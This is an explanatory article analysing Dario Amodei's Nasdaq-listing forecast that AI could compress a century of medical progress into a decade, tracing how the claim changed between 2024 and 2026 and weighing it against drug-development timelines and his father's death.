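# Dario Amodei's Nasdaq forecast: a century of medical progress in ten years

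## What Amodei said at the Nasdaq opening

On 19 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the artificial intelligence company Anthropic, said that sufficiently powerful AI, working with human researchers, could achieve a hundred years of scientific and medical progress in ten. He was speaking at the Nasdaq stock exchange in New York on the morning Anthropic's shares began trading there. Amodei has made similar forecasts since his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", and some go further. The Nasdaq forecast (the compression claim) is about the speed of progress. It is easily confused with the stronger claim that particular diseases will be gone within ten years (the cure claim).

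### Amodei, Anthropic and the listing

Amodei, who is 43, was a scientist before he worked on AI. According to ABC News' *Who is Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic?* (2026), he earned a doctorate in biophysics at Princeton, then applied machine learning to biomedical data as a fellow at Stanford's medical school. He next worked at Google Brain, then Google's AI laboratory, before moving to OpenAI. As vice president of research there, he helped lead the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, forerunners of the models behind ChatGPT. In 2021 he, his sister Daniela and five other OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. According to Huamani's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), they wanted a company that put safety more clearly first.

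Anthropic's main product is Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and work through long tasks. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Medicine is one of its target markets. CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks* (2026) covers Claude Science, which Anthropic says can drive breakthroughs in drug discovery and which outside experts think could also be lucrative. Amodei therefore has a large financial interest in people believing what he says about the future of medical research, a subject in which he also has some training.

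A share listing, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of its shares to the public. Afterwards anyone can buy and sell them on an exchange. Before the sale, the company has to file a prospectus, a legal document that describes its finances, its ownership and the risks to investors. Its managers also go on a roadshow, a series of presentations to possible investors, and the interest they find helps them and their banks set a price. Anthropic's roadshow included a film of about 42 minutes, which the company released to the public in the week before the listing.

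Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on Wednesday 18 November, above the range of $70 to $78 it had first given investors. The offering came to about $81 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). Singh (2026) reports in *At Anthropic’s $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father* that about $79.4 billion of this, before fees, was to go to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. A separate private sale at the same price was to raise another $26 billion from buyers including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. The first public trade, at $111.50, valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion, but its value had fallen to $1.75 trillion by the end of the day.

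Investors in the offering had committed their money the evening before, so Amodei was not, strictly, selling them anything when he spoke on Thursday morning. The roadshow film, by contrast, was a sales pitch. This is a reason to give the speech slightly more credit as a statement of what he thinks, but only slightly, because the shares were about to start trading and he still owned a great many of them. Before the price went up, ABC News valued the stake each founder would keep at more than $17 billion.

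### The speech

Amodei spoke shortly before the opening bell, with the other founders around him on the podium. Anthropic released his remarks after the ceremony, and TechCrunch, a technology news site, published a transcript, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026) draws on. The most detailed press account of what he said about medicine is *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* in Open Magazine, an Indian news weekly. The financial news service Sina Finance (新浪财经) covered the later part of the speech live in Chinese, in *Anthropic首席执行官：AI 是人类历史上具有里程碑意* (2026). That report starts mid-speech, on the subject of safety, and continues to his closing line without mentioning medical research, so the medical passage probably came first.

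In that passage Amodei talked about his father, who died of a disease for which a treatment arrived a few years later, and about how slowly medical progress can reach the people who need it. The compression claim is part of the same argument, that if turning a discovery into a treatment takes too long, AI could help by shortening the time.

A century of progress in a decade means an average speed ten times the old one. The hundred years before the speech included the discovery of penicillin and the structure of DNA, the polio vaccine, the first successful organ transplants, chemotherapy, statins and the sequencing of the human genome. Amodei proposes that the progress the next hundred years would have brought at the usual pace might come in about ten.

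"Progress" has no agreed unit, so the forecast's meaning depends on how a reader measures it. One could count findings about how diseases work, new drugs that regulators approve, or years of healthy life, and these can grow at very different rates. A decade might bring a century's worth of knowledge about proteins but far less than a century's worth of added life expectancy, because the knowledge has to be turned into treatments and the treatments have to reach people. The press accounts do not show Amodei choosing among these measures.

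He did offer some evidence. Researchers in four fields, he said, were finding that with Claude's help their work took a fraction of the time they had needed only a few years earlier. The four were:

- protein folding, the study of how a chain of amino acids takes up the three-dimensional shape that determines what a protein does;
- drug design, the search for a molecule that will act on a chosen protein in a useful way;
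- cancer genetics, which looks for the mutations that start a tumour or keep it growing;
- the administration of clinical trials, meaning the work of recruiting patients, coordinating hospitals, handling data and preparing documents for regulators.

Open Magazine reports no names, studies or measurements from him to support this. "A fraction of the time" could mean a half or a hundredth, and it could refer to a whole project or to one step, such as reading the literature or writing analysis code. By itself, it is weak evidence for a tenfold speed-up in medicine. How much it could support depends on which stages of developing a treatment take less time.

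### From an idea to a patient

Work on a new drug usually starts with a target, most often a protein that a disease depends on. Researchers look for a molecule that acts on the target, then improve it and test it in computer simulations, cells and animals. This preclinical work commonly takes several years. If the results are good enough, the developer asks a regulator (in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration) for permission to test the drug in people. In phase 1, researchers give it to a few dozen volunteers, mainly to find out whether it is safe and at what dose. In phase 2, they give it to perhaps a few hundred patients and look for early signs that it helps. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or the existing treatment in a large group, often thousands of people, to establish whether it works and to catch side effects too rare to show up earlier. The developer then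 submits the results to the regulator, which takes up to a year or so to decide whether to approve the drug. The whole process often lasts more than ten years. Most candidates fail, many of them in phase 2, when a drug that looked convincing in animals turns out to do little for patients.

Three of Amodei's four fields, protein folding, drug design and cancer genetics, belong to the preclinical stage. Faster work in any of them would give researchers more drug candidates, and perhaps better ones, sooner. The fourth field is the organisation of trials in people. A hospital might find suitable patients in two weeks instead of six months, but doctors would still have to follow those patients for just as long to learn whether a tumour comes back.

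"At this point, all we have are early results," Amodei told the audience. He added that experiments and clinical trials "will still take time", although he thought AI could speed them up substantially too. Suppose, for illustration, that a drug takes twelve years, four of them preclinical and eight in trials and review. If AI cut the preclinical years to nothing, the drug would still take eight years, and development would be only 1.5 times faster. To get near a factor of ten for a single drug, the trials would have to become much shorter as well. "Progress" could instead mean many more drugs in trials at the same time, or drugs that fail far less often. Slow trials would be less of a problem for the forecast on that reading.

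### The rest of the speech

Medicine was one of several subjects Amodei covered. He also named three dangers: misuse of AI by individuals or states, economic disruption, and loss of human control over the systems. The live report makes the order of his remarks clearer from this point. He said that people have to understand AI and steer its development, and that Anthropic had been a pioneer in trying to do so. He said the hardest safety work was still to come. He promised that the company would pace its training and release of models for as long as safety required, whatever the commercial or political pressure.

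He then said the listing would strengthen Anthropic's finances and its resolve to do the right thing. He also said AI could help lift people out of poverty and protect democracy, and might even improve the offices that issue driving licences. He closed by calling the arrival of AI a landmark moment in human history and a rare chance to guide it in a better direction.

In the press accounts, Amodei gave a number only for the medical benefit, which is also the one he qualified most.

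### What the claim depends on

According to Open Magazine, Amodei said AI could compress a century of medical progress into ten years if it is powerful enough and humans work with it. The magazine paraphrases him here, so the exact wording may be its own. But it quotes his remark about early results directly, and that remark also supports a cautious reading. The magazine adds that Amodei was not saying AI had already produced a century's worth of advances.

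Each part of the wording weakens the forecast. "Could" gives no probability, so someone could honestly say it whether they thought the chance was one in ten or nine in ten. The part about humans means that researchers, doctors and regulators stay in the process and work at their own speeds. "Sufficiently powerful" weakens it most, because it leaves the starting date open. On the natural reading, the ten years begin when AI of the required kind exists, not on the day of the speech. That makes the claim hard to test, because if medicine in 2036 looks much as it would have looked anyway, a defender can always reply that the AI was not yet powerful enough. Fixing the threshold in advance makes the claim testable. Amodei did roughly that in the 2024 essay, which defines "powerful AI" as a system more capable than leading experts in most fields, able to work alone for long periods and to run as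 many copies at once.

Most of this is missing from the headlines. Open Magazine ran its careful article under a title that asks whether AI can deliver a hundred years of medical progress in ten and answers that Amodei "Thinks So". Other headlines from that month are much less qualified. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) has him promising an outcome, with Alzheimer's disease added and a deadline of a decade. Ramesh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years*, is milder, saying only that AI "could help". But both appeared on or about 12 November, a week before the speech, and both are about the roadshow film. A reader who saw them alongside the reports from Nasdaq could easily suppose that Amodei had promised an end to cancer in his speech there.

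### Whether he named any diseases

东方财富网's *Anthropic CEO惊人预言：AI或在十年内攻克癌症、心脏病和精神疾病！* (2026), a report on a Chinese finance portal, quotes Amodei in the film predicting that cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness would be relics of the past in under ten years. The press accounts do not establish whether he also named specific diseases in the speech. Open Magazine's version of the medical passage names only cancer, in the phrase "cancer genetics", as a field where researchers use Claude. Neither that version nor the part of the speech that 新浪财经 covers mentions Alzheimer's disease or mental illness. None of these reports reproduces his remarks in full, but the transcript that TechCrunch published would settle the question.

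It seems more likely than not that he left the list out. Reporters had seized on those four diseases the week before, so they would likely have reported it if he had repeated the list from the podium, minutes before the largest share listing on record. The lack of such reports is only weak evidence, however. The accounts show that Amodei made a conditional claim at Nasdaq about the speed of research, and none of them mentions him repeating that cancer, Alzheimer's disease or mental illness will be gone within ten years.

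## How the forecast changed between 2024 and 2026

Amodei had been making versions of the Nasdaq forecast for two years. Over that time, the speed-up he predicted stayed at about tenfold, and the date by which he expected results hardly moved. But he made much firmer claims about particular diseases, and he did not always mention the conditions he had originally attached to the forecast.

### The 2024 essay

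Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, tried to describe the five to ten years after the arrival of powerful AI. By his full definition, such a system has six properties:

- it is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming and mathematics;
- it can use everything a person working remotely can use, such as text, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet;
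- it can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks;
- it has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer;
- its owners can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed;
- the copies can work on separate tasks or together on one.

Amodei summed up the AI system he had in mind as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His forecast of five to ten years counts from when such a system exists. He thought that could happen as early as 2026 or could take much longer, and he put the question of timing aside. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a later essay about the risks of AI, he repeated the definition and asked readers to suppose that the country of geniuses appeared in about 2027, though he allowed that it might be considerably further off.

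Amodei's main prediction in 2024 was that powerful AI would let people make, in 5 to 10 years, the progress that human biologists would otherwise have made in the next 50 to 100. He called this the "compressed 21st century". Both ends of the range imply a tenfold speedup. He argued that a small number of discoveries drive most progress in biology and that powerful AI could produce them at least ten times as fast. He did not rule out a much larger speedup over the same period, but he was very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into a single year, because experiments take time.

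He then guessed at what a century of progress would include, warning that his list did not rest on "any rigorous methodology" and would "almost certainly prove wrong in the details". He thought cancer deaths and new cases could each fall by 95% or more, though some rare and difficult types would remain. He predicted that Alzheimer's disease could be prevented, but said existing damage might be very hard to reverse. He grouped heart disease with diabetes and autoimmune disease in a catch-all category, for which he forecast only "improved treatment". He thought most of the diseases in that category would be easier to solve than cancer or Alzheimer's, and noted that deaths from heart disease had already fallen by more than half. His boldest prediction was that most mental illness "can probably be cured", including depression, schizophrenia, addiction and post-traumatic stress disorder, though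 he admitted he was no expert in psychiatric disease.

Preventing a disease, reducing deaths from it and curing it are different goals. Prevention stops new cases but doesn't help people who are already ill. Greatly reducing deaths can increase the number of people living with a disease, as happened with HIV once drugs could control it. Curing patients doesn't stop new cases. A disease will disappear from ordinary life only if prevention reaches nearly everyone or a cure is so easy that catching the disease hardly matters.

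Amodei also thought that if powerful AI came early, the world might achieve the whole list "7-12 years from now", or between 2031 and 2036, counting from October 2024. He did not expect everyone to benefit by then, and guessed that perhaps half of the health benefits would reach the poorest countries within five to ten years.

He later said much the same on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. According to *Anthropic CEO阿莫代伊预言：癌症、心脏病等重大疾病或在10年内成为历史* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, he spoke on the programme of treatments for most cancers, prevention of Alzheimer's and a doubled human lifespan. The essay makes similar claims about all three.

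### August and September 2026

By August 2026 critics were accusing Amodei of feeding public hostility to AI with his warnings about lost jobs and concentrated power. He replied on X on 15 August, which was unusual for him, according to Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026). He denied that his message had been too negative and cited the 2024 essay as evidence.

Amodei did accept a different complaint, writing that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world", where "we" means AI companies, including Anthropic. *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (Constantin, 2026) also quotes him as writing that the claim that AI would cure cancer had become "more a cliché than it is inspiring", that most people thought it deceptive, and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer".

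Amodei was writing about how to win public trust, and he didn't forecast when a cure would come or how likely one was. But almost two years after the essay, he was saying that the big medical triumphs had not come, although he had every reason to point to them if they had. This doesn't count against the 2024 forecast, because the forecast period starts only when powerful AI exists. The post does make his later statements look odd, since he had just told his own industry that predictions of this kind no longer persuade anybody.

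Less than six weeks later, on 23 September, Mion (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* that Amodei thought AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years. 凤凰网 traces the prediction to an article by Amodei and gives the period as the *next* five to ten years. If that paraphrase is accurate, he was now counting from the present day rather than from the arrival of powerful AI.

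The change is smaller than it looks, because in 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI might arrive in 2026. On that early timeline, the two starting points nearly coincide. But readers who do not share that timeline could not tell from the September version, as these outlets reported it, that the forecast had ever depended on a particular kind of AI.

### The founders' letter

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus for the share sale, is dated 26 October. Turner (2026), in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*, quotes the sentence on medicine from the seven founders' accompanying letter. The founders write that AI "will profoundly accelerate" biological and medical progress, "potentially curing" long-standing illnesses such as cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infections.

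The founders wrote "will" about speed and "potentially" about cures, which separates the two claims more clearly than any of Amodei's other statements. Their sentence gives no figure for the acceleration and no timeframe for the cures. It also omits mental illness, which had its own section in Amodei's 2024 essay, but the list begins with "including", so the omission is not a retraction. The forecast for heart disease had risen from better treatment to a possible cure.

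For its web page about the offering, Anthropic chose a milder sentence, in which AI "could", "if managed well", "bring cures for major diseases within reach". The founders may have hedged because lawyers read prospectuses closely and investors can sue a company over materially misleading statements in them. That can't fully explain the difference in tone, though, because the roadshow film was part of the same offering.

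### The roadshow film

Anthropic released the film on 10 November. In *Disease relics*, a blog post from the same day, Reece (2026) transcribes the passage in which Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". Amodei then argued that the company that gets the risks right will be the one society trusts to deliver the benefits, which makes the medical forecast part of a case for Anthropic as a business.

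Amodei's only hedge in the sentence is "I think", but he stated a condition nearby. 东方财富网 quotes him on what people could create "if we get it right", and 凤凰网 reports that he meant an age of miracles, in which humanity solves problems thousands of years old. It seems fair to apply that condition to the four diseases as well, but it concerns handling AI well, whereas the timeline in the essay depended on how capable the AI was.

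The forecast in the film is stronger than the 2024 list for all four conditions. In 2024, Amodei expected rare cancers to persist and people who already had Alzheimer's to be left with lasting damage, but the film mentions neither exception. The forecast for mental illness no longer includes the qualifiers "most" and "probably". Over the two years, the forecast for heart disease changed the most, from "improved treatment" to the disease becoming a relic.

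It is hard to say how literally he meant "relics". In the essay he had hoped that today's children would grow up to think of disease the way people now think of scurvy, smallpox or bubonic plague. Smallpox no longer exists outside laboratories, but scurvy and plague still occur, though they are rare and treatable. If Amodei had the same comparison in mind in November, he may have meant that the four diseases would stop being frightening, not that nobody would get them. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) took the weaker reading, that they would no longer be major unsolved challenges for medicine. Others took him literally. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the German politician Karl Lauterbach and several doctors called the timeline impossible.

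Amodei had kept the same date, however. Less than a decade from November 2026 means before November 2036, and 2036 was already the latest year in the essay's early scenario. He had stopped making the forecast conditional, as the essay had done.

The film also fits poorly with the August post. *앤트로픽 CEO "암·알츠하이머 10년내 과거 유물 될 것"* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, presents the two together. It adds that Anthropic announced its own drug discovery effort in October and that the company had opened a biology laboratory in San Francisco. Amodei could fairly reply that Anthropic was by then at least trying to find cures itself, but a company that has just started looking for drugs is many years from curing anyone with them.

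### Nasdaq, nine days later

At Nasdaq on 19 November, Amodei returned to the claim about speed, but this time he said it "could" happen if AI became powerful enough. A hundred years of progress in ten is the upper end of the 2024 range. He doesn't withdraw what he said in the film in any of the press accounts, and it seems unlikely that he changed his mind in nine days. He may well believe both statements, but the one at Nasdaq committed him to much less.

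| Statement | Condition | Period | Diseases named | Strength of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay, October 2024 | Powerful AI exists | 5–10 years after it arrives | Cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, mental illness, infections, genetic diseases and others | A "guess" and a "basic prediction" about speed; "possible" or "probably" for most diseases |
| Post on X, 15 August 2026 | None | None | Cancer | No forecast |
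| Article, September 2026, as the press reported it | None reported | The next 5–10 years | Most major diseases, as a group | "Could help cure" |
| Founders' letter, 26 October 2026 | None in the medical sentence | None | Cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, rare genetic diseases, major infections | "Will" for speed, "potentially" for cures |
| Roadshow film, 10 November 2026 | Getting AI right, mentioned nearby | Less than 10 years from the film | Cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, mental illness | "Will be", softened by "I think" |
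| Nasdaq speech, 19 November 2026 | Sufficiently powerful AI, working with people | 10 years, with no starting date | None reported as cured | "Could" |

### Why a century of progress might not cure cancer

In the 2024 essay, Amodei guessed that scientists without AI would cure or prevent most mental illness within the next hundred years, and concluded that with AI they might do it in five to ten. This conclusion assumes that AI can speed up research that much, and also that a century of ordinary research would be enough to cure or prevent most of these illnesses. The second assumption could be wrong even if AI speeds up research as much as Amodei hopes.

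Amodei wrote that death rates from cancer had been falling by about 2% a year for decades. A century of progress at that pace would bring them down to about 13% of where they started (0.98 multiplied by itself a hundred times). If AI compressed that century into ten years, 13 of every hundred people who would have died of cancer at the old rate still would. That would be an extraordinary medical achievement, but cancer would still be a common cause of death. Fifty years of progress in five, the lower end of his range, would leave 36 of the hundred. The 95% cut he thought possible would take almost 150 years at a steady 2% a year.

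Amodei could answer that the decline won't stay at 2%, because one great discovery might do more than decades of small improvements. He may be right, but the forecast for cancer would then depend on what the discoveries are, which a general speed-up doesn't determine.

The gap can be wider if one counts treatments. The United States has recently approved roughly fifty new drugs a year, so a decade that produced about five thousand would compress a century by that measure. Yet the average cancer drug, as Amodei noted in the essay, adds only a few months of life. Thousands more like it would help many patients, but most people with advanced cancer would still die of it.

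The film named four very different groups of illness. A lucky discovery could end one disease without faster progress in the rest of medicine, but it is hard to see all four groups disappearing by 2036 without an enormous general acceleration. Evidence against the compression claim is therefore mostly evidence against the cure claim too, though evidence for compression supports the cure claim much less.

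### What would show each claim false

The deadline for the cure claim is 10 November 2036. Amodei gave no measure in the film, but even on a lenient reading of "relics", he will have been wrong if any of the four conditions he named (cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness) is still a leading cause of death or disability that year in countries with good health care. A stricter test for cancer is the 95% reduction in the essay. To meet it within ten years, the death rate would have to fall by about 26% every year, some thirteen times as fast as the decline he cited. National death statistics take a year or more to appear, so the final result of either test would be known in about 2038.

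A fairly reliable answer should come sooner. The fall may be uneven, so a few ordinary years at the start would prove little. But trials take years, so a treatment that ends one of these diseases by 2036 would probably need to show very large effects in patients by about 2032. If doctors haven't seen such effects by then for even one of the four, the claim is almost certainly false.

The deadline for the compression claim is ten years after the first AI system that fits the 2024 definition, which would be 2037 if such a system appears in 2027. Amodei suggested picturing a century of progress as "10 CRISPRs and 50 CAR-Ts". CRISPR is a method for editing genes, and CAR-T is a therapy that reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. If biologists in 2037 can name only a handful of advances that important from the previous ten years, progress did not speed up tenfold.

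People will argue about which system, if any, met the definition, and it would be better to settle that at the time than in 2037. If no system has met it by then, the film's deadline will have passed, but the compression claim will still be untested.

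## The death of Amodei's father as an argument for speed

Riccardo Amodei, the father of Dario and Daniela, died in 2006 after a long illness. Dario Amodei says that within three or four years of his father's death, doctors could cure about 95% of people with the same disease. He told a short version of this story at Nasdaq to explain why he wants medical research to go faster. He had told a longer version in July 2025, in an interview with the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz.

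### What Amodei has said about the illness

Amodei's fullest account of his father's death is in a transcript of Kantrowitz's podcast published by The Singju Post (2025). Kantrowitz raised the subject because people who had known Amodei for years had told him that the illness affected Amodei greatly. Amodei replied that his father "was ill for a long time and eventually died in 2006". Amodei had recently started at Princeton, where he was working on cosmology and meant to become a theoretical physicist. The death helped persuade him to move into biology, "to try and address human illnesses". He said that the cure rate for the disease rose from 50% to roughly 95% in the three or four years after his father died.

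Kantrowitz's Big Technology profile, *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), adds that Riccardo was Italian, had trained as a leathersmith and had a rare illness.

Amodei told the story more briefly at Nasdaq. According to Open Magazine, he spoke about how he and his sister lost their father, and about a treatment that came a few years too late. Singh, who drew on the Guardian's live account of the ceremony, mentions the 95% cure rate and the gap of "three or four years" alongside the speech, but the estimate of the gap comes from the 2025 interview. The press accounts don't show whether Amodei repeated either figure in the speech.

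These accounts agree on the outline, but some details are inconsistent. When Kantrowitz said he had heard that the illness was "largely incurable" at the time, Amodei answered "Yes", but moments later he said the cure rate had been 50%. Perhaps half of all patients recovered and Riccardo had a form that doctors could not treat, or perhaps Amodei was agreeing loosely with the question. The profile describes the disease as going from 50% fatal to 95% curable, which matches Amodei's figures only if everyone who isn't cured dies of it. Amodei also misspoke in the interview when he said that his father died because of cures that could have come "a few years later". The profile corrects the last word to "earlier", which is plainly what he meant.

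Amodei did not name the disease in the interview, and neither the profile nor the press accounts of the speech identify it. So an outsider can't check the cure rates or find out what delayed the treatment.

### The argument

Amodei tells the story as a memory, but it contains an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Effective treatments often arrive years later than they could have.
2. Some people die in the meantime who would otherwise have lived.
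3. AI could shorten the wait.
4. So there is a moral reason to develop AI and use it in medicine quickly.

It is hard to dispute that people die when treatments come late. Amodei told Kantrowitz that the person who found the cure for his father's illness saved many patients but "could have saved even more people's lives" by finding it a few years sooner. An earlier treatment might have saved his father, Riccardo. Most of the people whom faster research might save in the 2030s are not ill yet, and few of them would ever know how close they had come to dying. Their deaths would matter as much as Riccardo's, but a story about one family makes such losses easier to picture.

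The claim about AI needs separate support, which Amodei drew from his own research. After Princeton he studied proteins in and around tumours at Stanford, looking for signs of cancer cells that spread. He told Kantrowitz that the complexity of biology had come to seem "beyond human scale", because understanding it would take hundreds or thousands of researchers, who often struggled to combine what they knew. He thought AI was the only technology that could overcome that limit.

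That may well be true of biology as a whole, but it doesn't fit his father's disease well. Human researchers found a treatment by about 2010, long before anything like Claude existed, so AI could only have helped them find it sooner.

Under this argument, speed has value, but people still have to weigh that value against whatever speed puts at risk, so the conclusion is also weaker than "go as fast as possible".

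### What a delay costs

The number of deaths caused by a delay in a treatment is easy to estimate from how many people get the disease each year, how much the treatment lowers their risk of dying, and how many years late it is. Suppose a disease strikes 10,000 people a year and kills 50% of them, and a new treatment cuts that to 5% but arrives three years later than it could have.

The treatment reduces deaths among each year's patients from 5,000 to 500. Each year of delay therefore results in 4,500 more deaths, or about twelve a day, and a three-year delay results in 13,500. This assumes that the treatment reaches every patient as soon as it exists. If it reached only half of them, the delay would result in half as many additional deaths.

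The same numbers can show how much difference a given speed-up would make. Suppose the treatment takes twelve years to develop and faster work shortens the whole process evenly.

| Speed of development | Years taken | Years gained | Fewer deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual speed | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| A third faster | 9 | 3 | 13,500 |
| Twice as fast | 6 | 6 | 27,000 |
| Ten times as fast | 1.2 | 10.8 | 48,600 |

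If a treatment takes twelve years to develop, doubling the speed saves six years, more than half of the nearly eleven saved by multiplying it by ten. Riccardo needed his treatment about four years sooner, or somewhat more, since it had to come before he was close to death. If it also took twelve years to develop, working a little over 1.5 times as fast would have been enough.

Riccardo Amodei missed a cure by a few years, so his story is a good argument for even a modest acceleration, but it gives little reason to insist on a tenfold one. A tenfold speed-up matters more for diseases whose cures are far away. If the treatment in the example were fifty years away, doubling the speed of research would bring it in 25 years, and a tenfold speed-up would bring it in five. Having it twenty years sooner would prevent another 90,000 deaths. Much of the value of compressing a century of progress into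 a decade would come from cases like this, in which today's patients are far from a cure.

### What one case can show

If Amodei's figures are right, his father's case shows that a few years can decide whether a patient lives. To support his Nasdaq forecast, the case would also have to show that AI could have avoided that delay, which depends on what was happening during those years.

Trials in people usually take years, so if a new drug was curing 95% of patients by 2009 or 2010, researchers had probably already found it when Riccardo died and may have been testing it. In that case, better protein models or quicker drug design in 2006 would have come too late for him. To save him, AI would have had to speed up the discovery years earlier or shorten the trials. But the breakthrough may have been something other than a new drug, such as a new combination of old ones that nobody had thought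 to try. Lack of money, slow recruitment of patients or slow adoption by hospitals may also have caused the delay, and AI would help with some of these much more than others. Amodei did not tell Kantrowitz enough about the treatment's history to show which explanation is right.

It is also unclear how often such near misses happen. Someone whose father died in 2006 of a disease that is still incurable has no such story to tell, so the stories we hear will make near misses seem more common than they are. The improvement was also unusually large. Many new treatments, including the average cancer drug, help only a little. If the treatment in the example had cut deaths from 50% to 48%, a three-year delay would have caused 600 extra deaths instead of 13,500. That is still a serious loss, but those patients would gain far more from a better treatment than from getting this one sooner.

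One could even take the case as an example of medicine working quickly. Singh observes that three or four years might seem remarkably fast to a scientist, although a family can lose someone in that time. Raising the cure rate from 50% to 95% within four years is about as good as medical progress gets, and it happened without the kind of AI that Amodei now sells.

### His answer to being called a doomer

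In 2025 Amodei used the story mainly to defend himself. Critics had called him a "doomer", a mocking name for people who think AI will probably end in catastrophe, after he warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. He had also opposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI and called for limits on selling advanced chips to China. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, which Amodei called an "outrageous lie".

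Amodei told Kantrowitz that being called a "doomer" made him angry because his father had died of an illness for which a cure was found soon afterwards, so he understood what AI could do for people. He thought some of those cheering for faster AI on social media had no real sense of its benefits, and said they "completely lack any moral credibility" when they called him a doomer. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, reports that his father's death motivated both his hurry to develop AI and his warnings about it.

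Amodei's account of his father's death convincingly answers the charge that he doesn't care about the benefits of AI. But his critics also objected to his policies, and his father's death has little bearing on those or on his disagreement with Nvidia about chips. Nvidia's spokesperson replied that lobbying for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain, would hold back innovation and make AI less safe.

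The criticism continued up to the listing. *'Panic-inducing'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the US senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei in October of an "alarmist approach" to AI. In the 2025 interview, Amodei had said that he warned about the risks "so that we don't have to slow down", but that he would favour slowing a lot if models got a few years ahead while the methods for controlling them stood still. In September 2026 he announced a precautionary slowdown, which critics who called him a "doomer" had accused him of wanting. *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (PBS News, 2026) quotes him saying that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

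Huamani reports that Amodei compared AI progress to driving when he spoke to CNBC on the day of the Nasdaq speech. He said it had been moving at 60 miles an hour and could now go at 200, but that Anthropic had chosen "maybe" 90 while it worked out how to do so safely.

By his own argument, a slowdown would mean that some people die waiting for treatment. In the invented example, 4,500 more people would die if a one-year pause in AI delayed the treatment by a full year. The real delay would probably be shorter, because trials already under way would continue and researchers could keep using the models they had. Hospitals and laboratories may also have a lot to gain from existing AI before they need anything stronger, and it is possible to speed up that work while training new models slowly. Amodei can therefore grieve over a late cure and favour a slowdown without contradicting himself, provided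 he thinks the reduction in risk is worth the delay in treatments.

### Telling it at a share listing

The press accounts of the ceremony record no objection to Amodei telling the story there. TechSpot had mocked his "latest wild prediction" a week earlier, but it was writing about the roadshow film. An objection would still be easy to make, because a son's grief is awkward to question, and that morning it gave a moral purpose to a company whose shares were about to go on sale to the public. According to ABC News, each founder planned to sell about $250 million of stock in the offering, based on Anthropic's initial price range.

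There is good evidence that Amodei is sincere, however. He changed fields around the time his father died, about fifteen years before Anthropic was founded. At Princeton he studied the retina, which had no obvious commercial appeal, and he didn't take a job in AI until November 2014, when he joined the Chinese search company Baidu. Jade Wang, who dated him in the early 2010s, told Big Technology that the death had shaped his life and that for his father the timing was the difference between "most likely dying and most likely living". Amodei told the story publicly sixteen months before the listing, and only after Kantrowitz asked.

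Amodei's sincerity is a reason to believe that he wants faster cures, but it doesn't make his forecast more likely to be right. It could even make the forecast less reliable, since people tend to overestimate the chances of things they badly want. Singh suggests judging Anthropic by how much of those three or four years it can help a scientist save. The press accounts of the speech don't report Amodei estimating how many years Claude has so far cut from the development of any treatment.

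## Why research could speed up tenfold, and what would slow it

Amodei's fullest argument for a tenfold speed-up is still in his 2024 essay. It is mainly about discovery, where it is plausible. But a new drug spends more than half of its development time in trials and review, which AI may do much less to shorten. If AI made only the earlier work ten times faster, a new drug would reach patients about 1.6 times as fast as now. Getting a century's worth of treatments in ten years would also require much shorter trials and far more drugs that succeed in them.

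### The case for more discoveries

Amodei borrows a way of thinking from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He asks how much faster science would go with more intelligence, and what it would run short of once intelligence was plentiful.

Amodei thinks a few discoveries drive most progress in biology, and he guesses that biologists make about one of them a year. Most are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as better microscopes, cheap genome sequencing, or optogenetics, which lets researchers make a nerve cell fire by shining light on it. He thinks that if AI raised the rate to ten a year, most of the rest of biology and medicine would follow.

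Amodei has several reasons for thinking that a shortage of talent limits these discoveries. The same few people often make them repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many come from small projects that nobody expected much of, so money doesn't seem to be the main constraint. And many could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general tool for editing genes. He suspects that someone could make hundreds of discoveries like this by connecting facts already in the literature.

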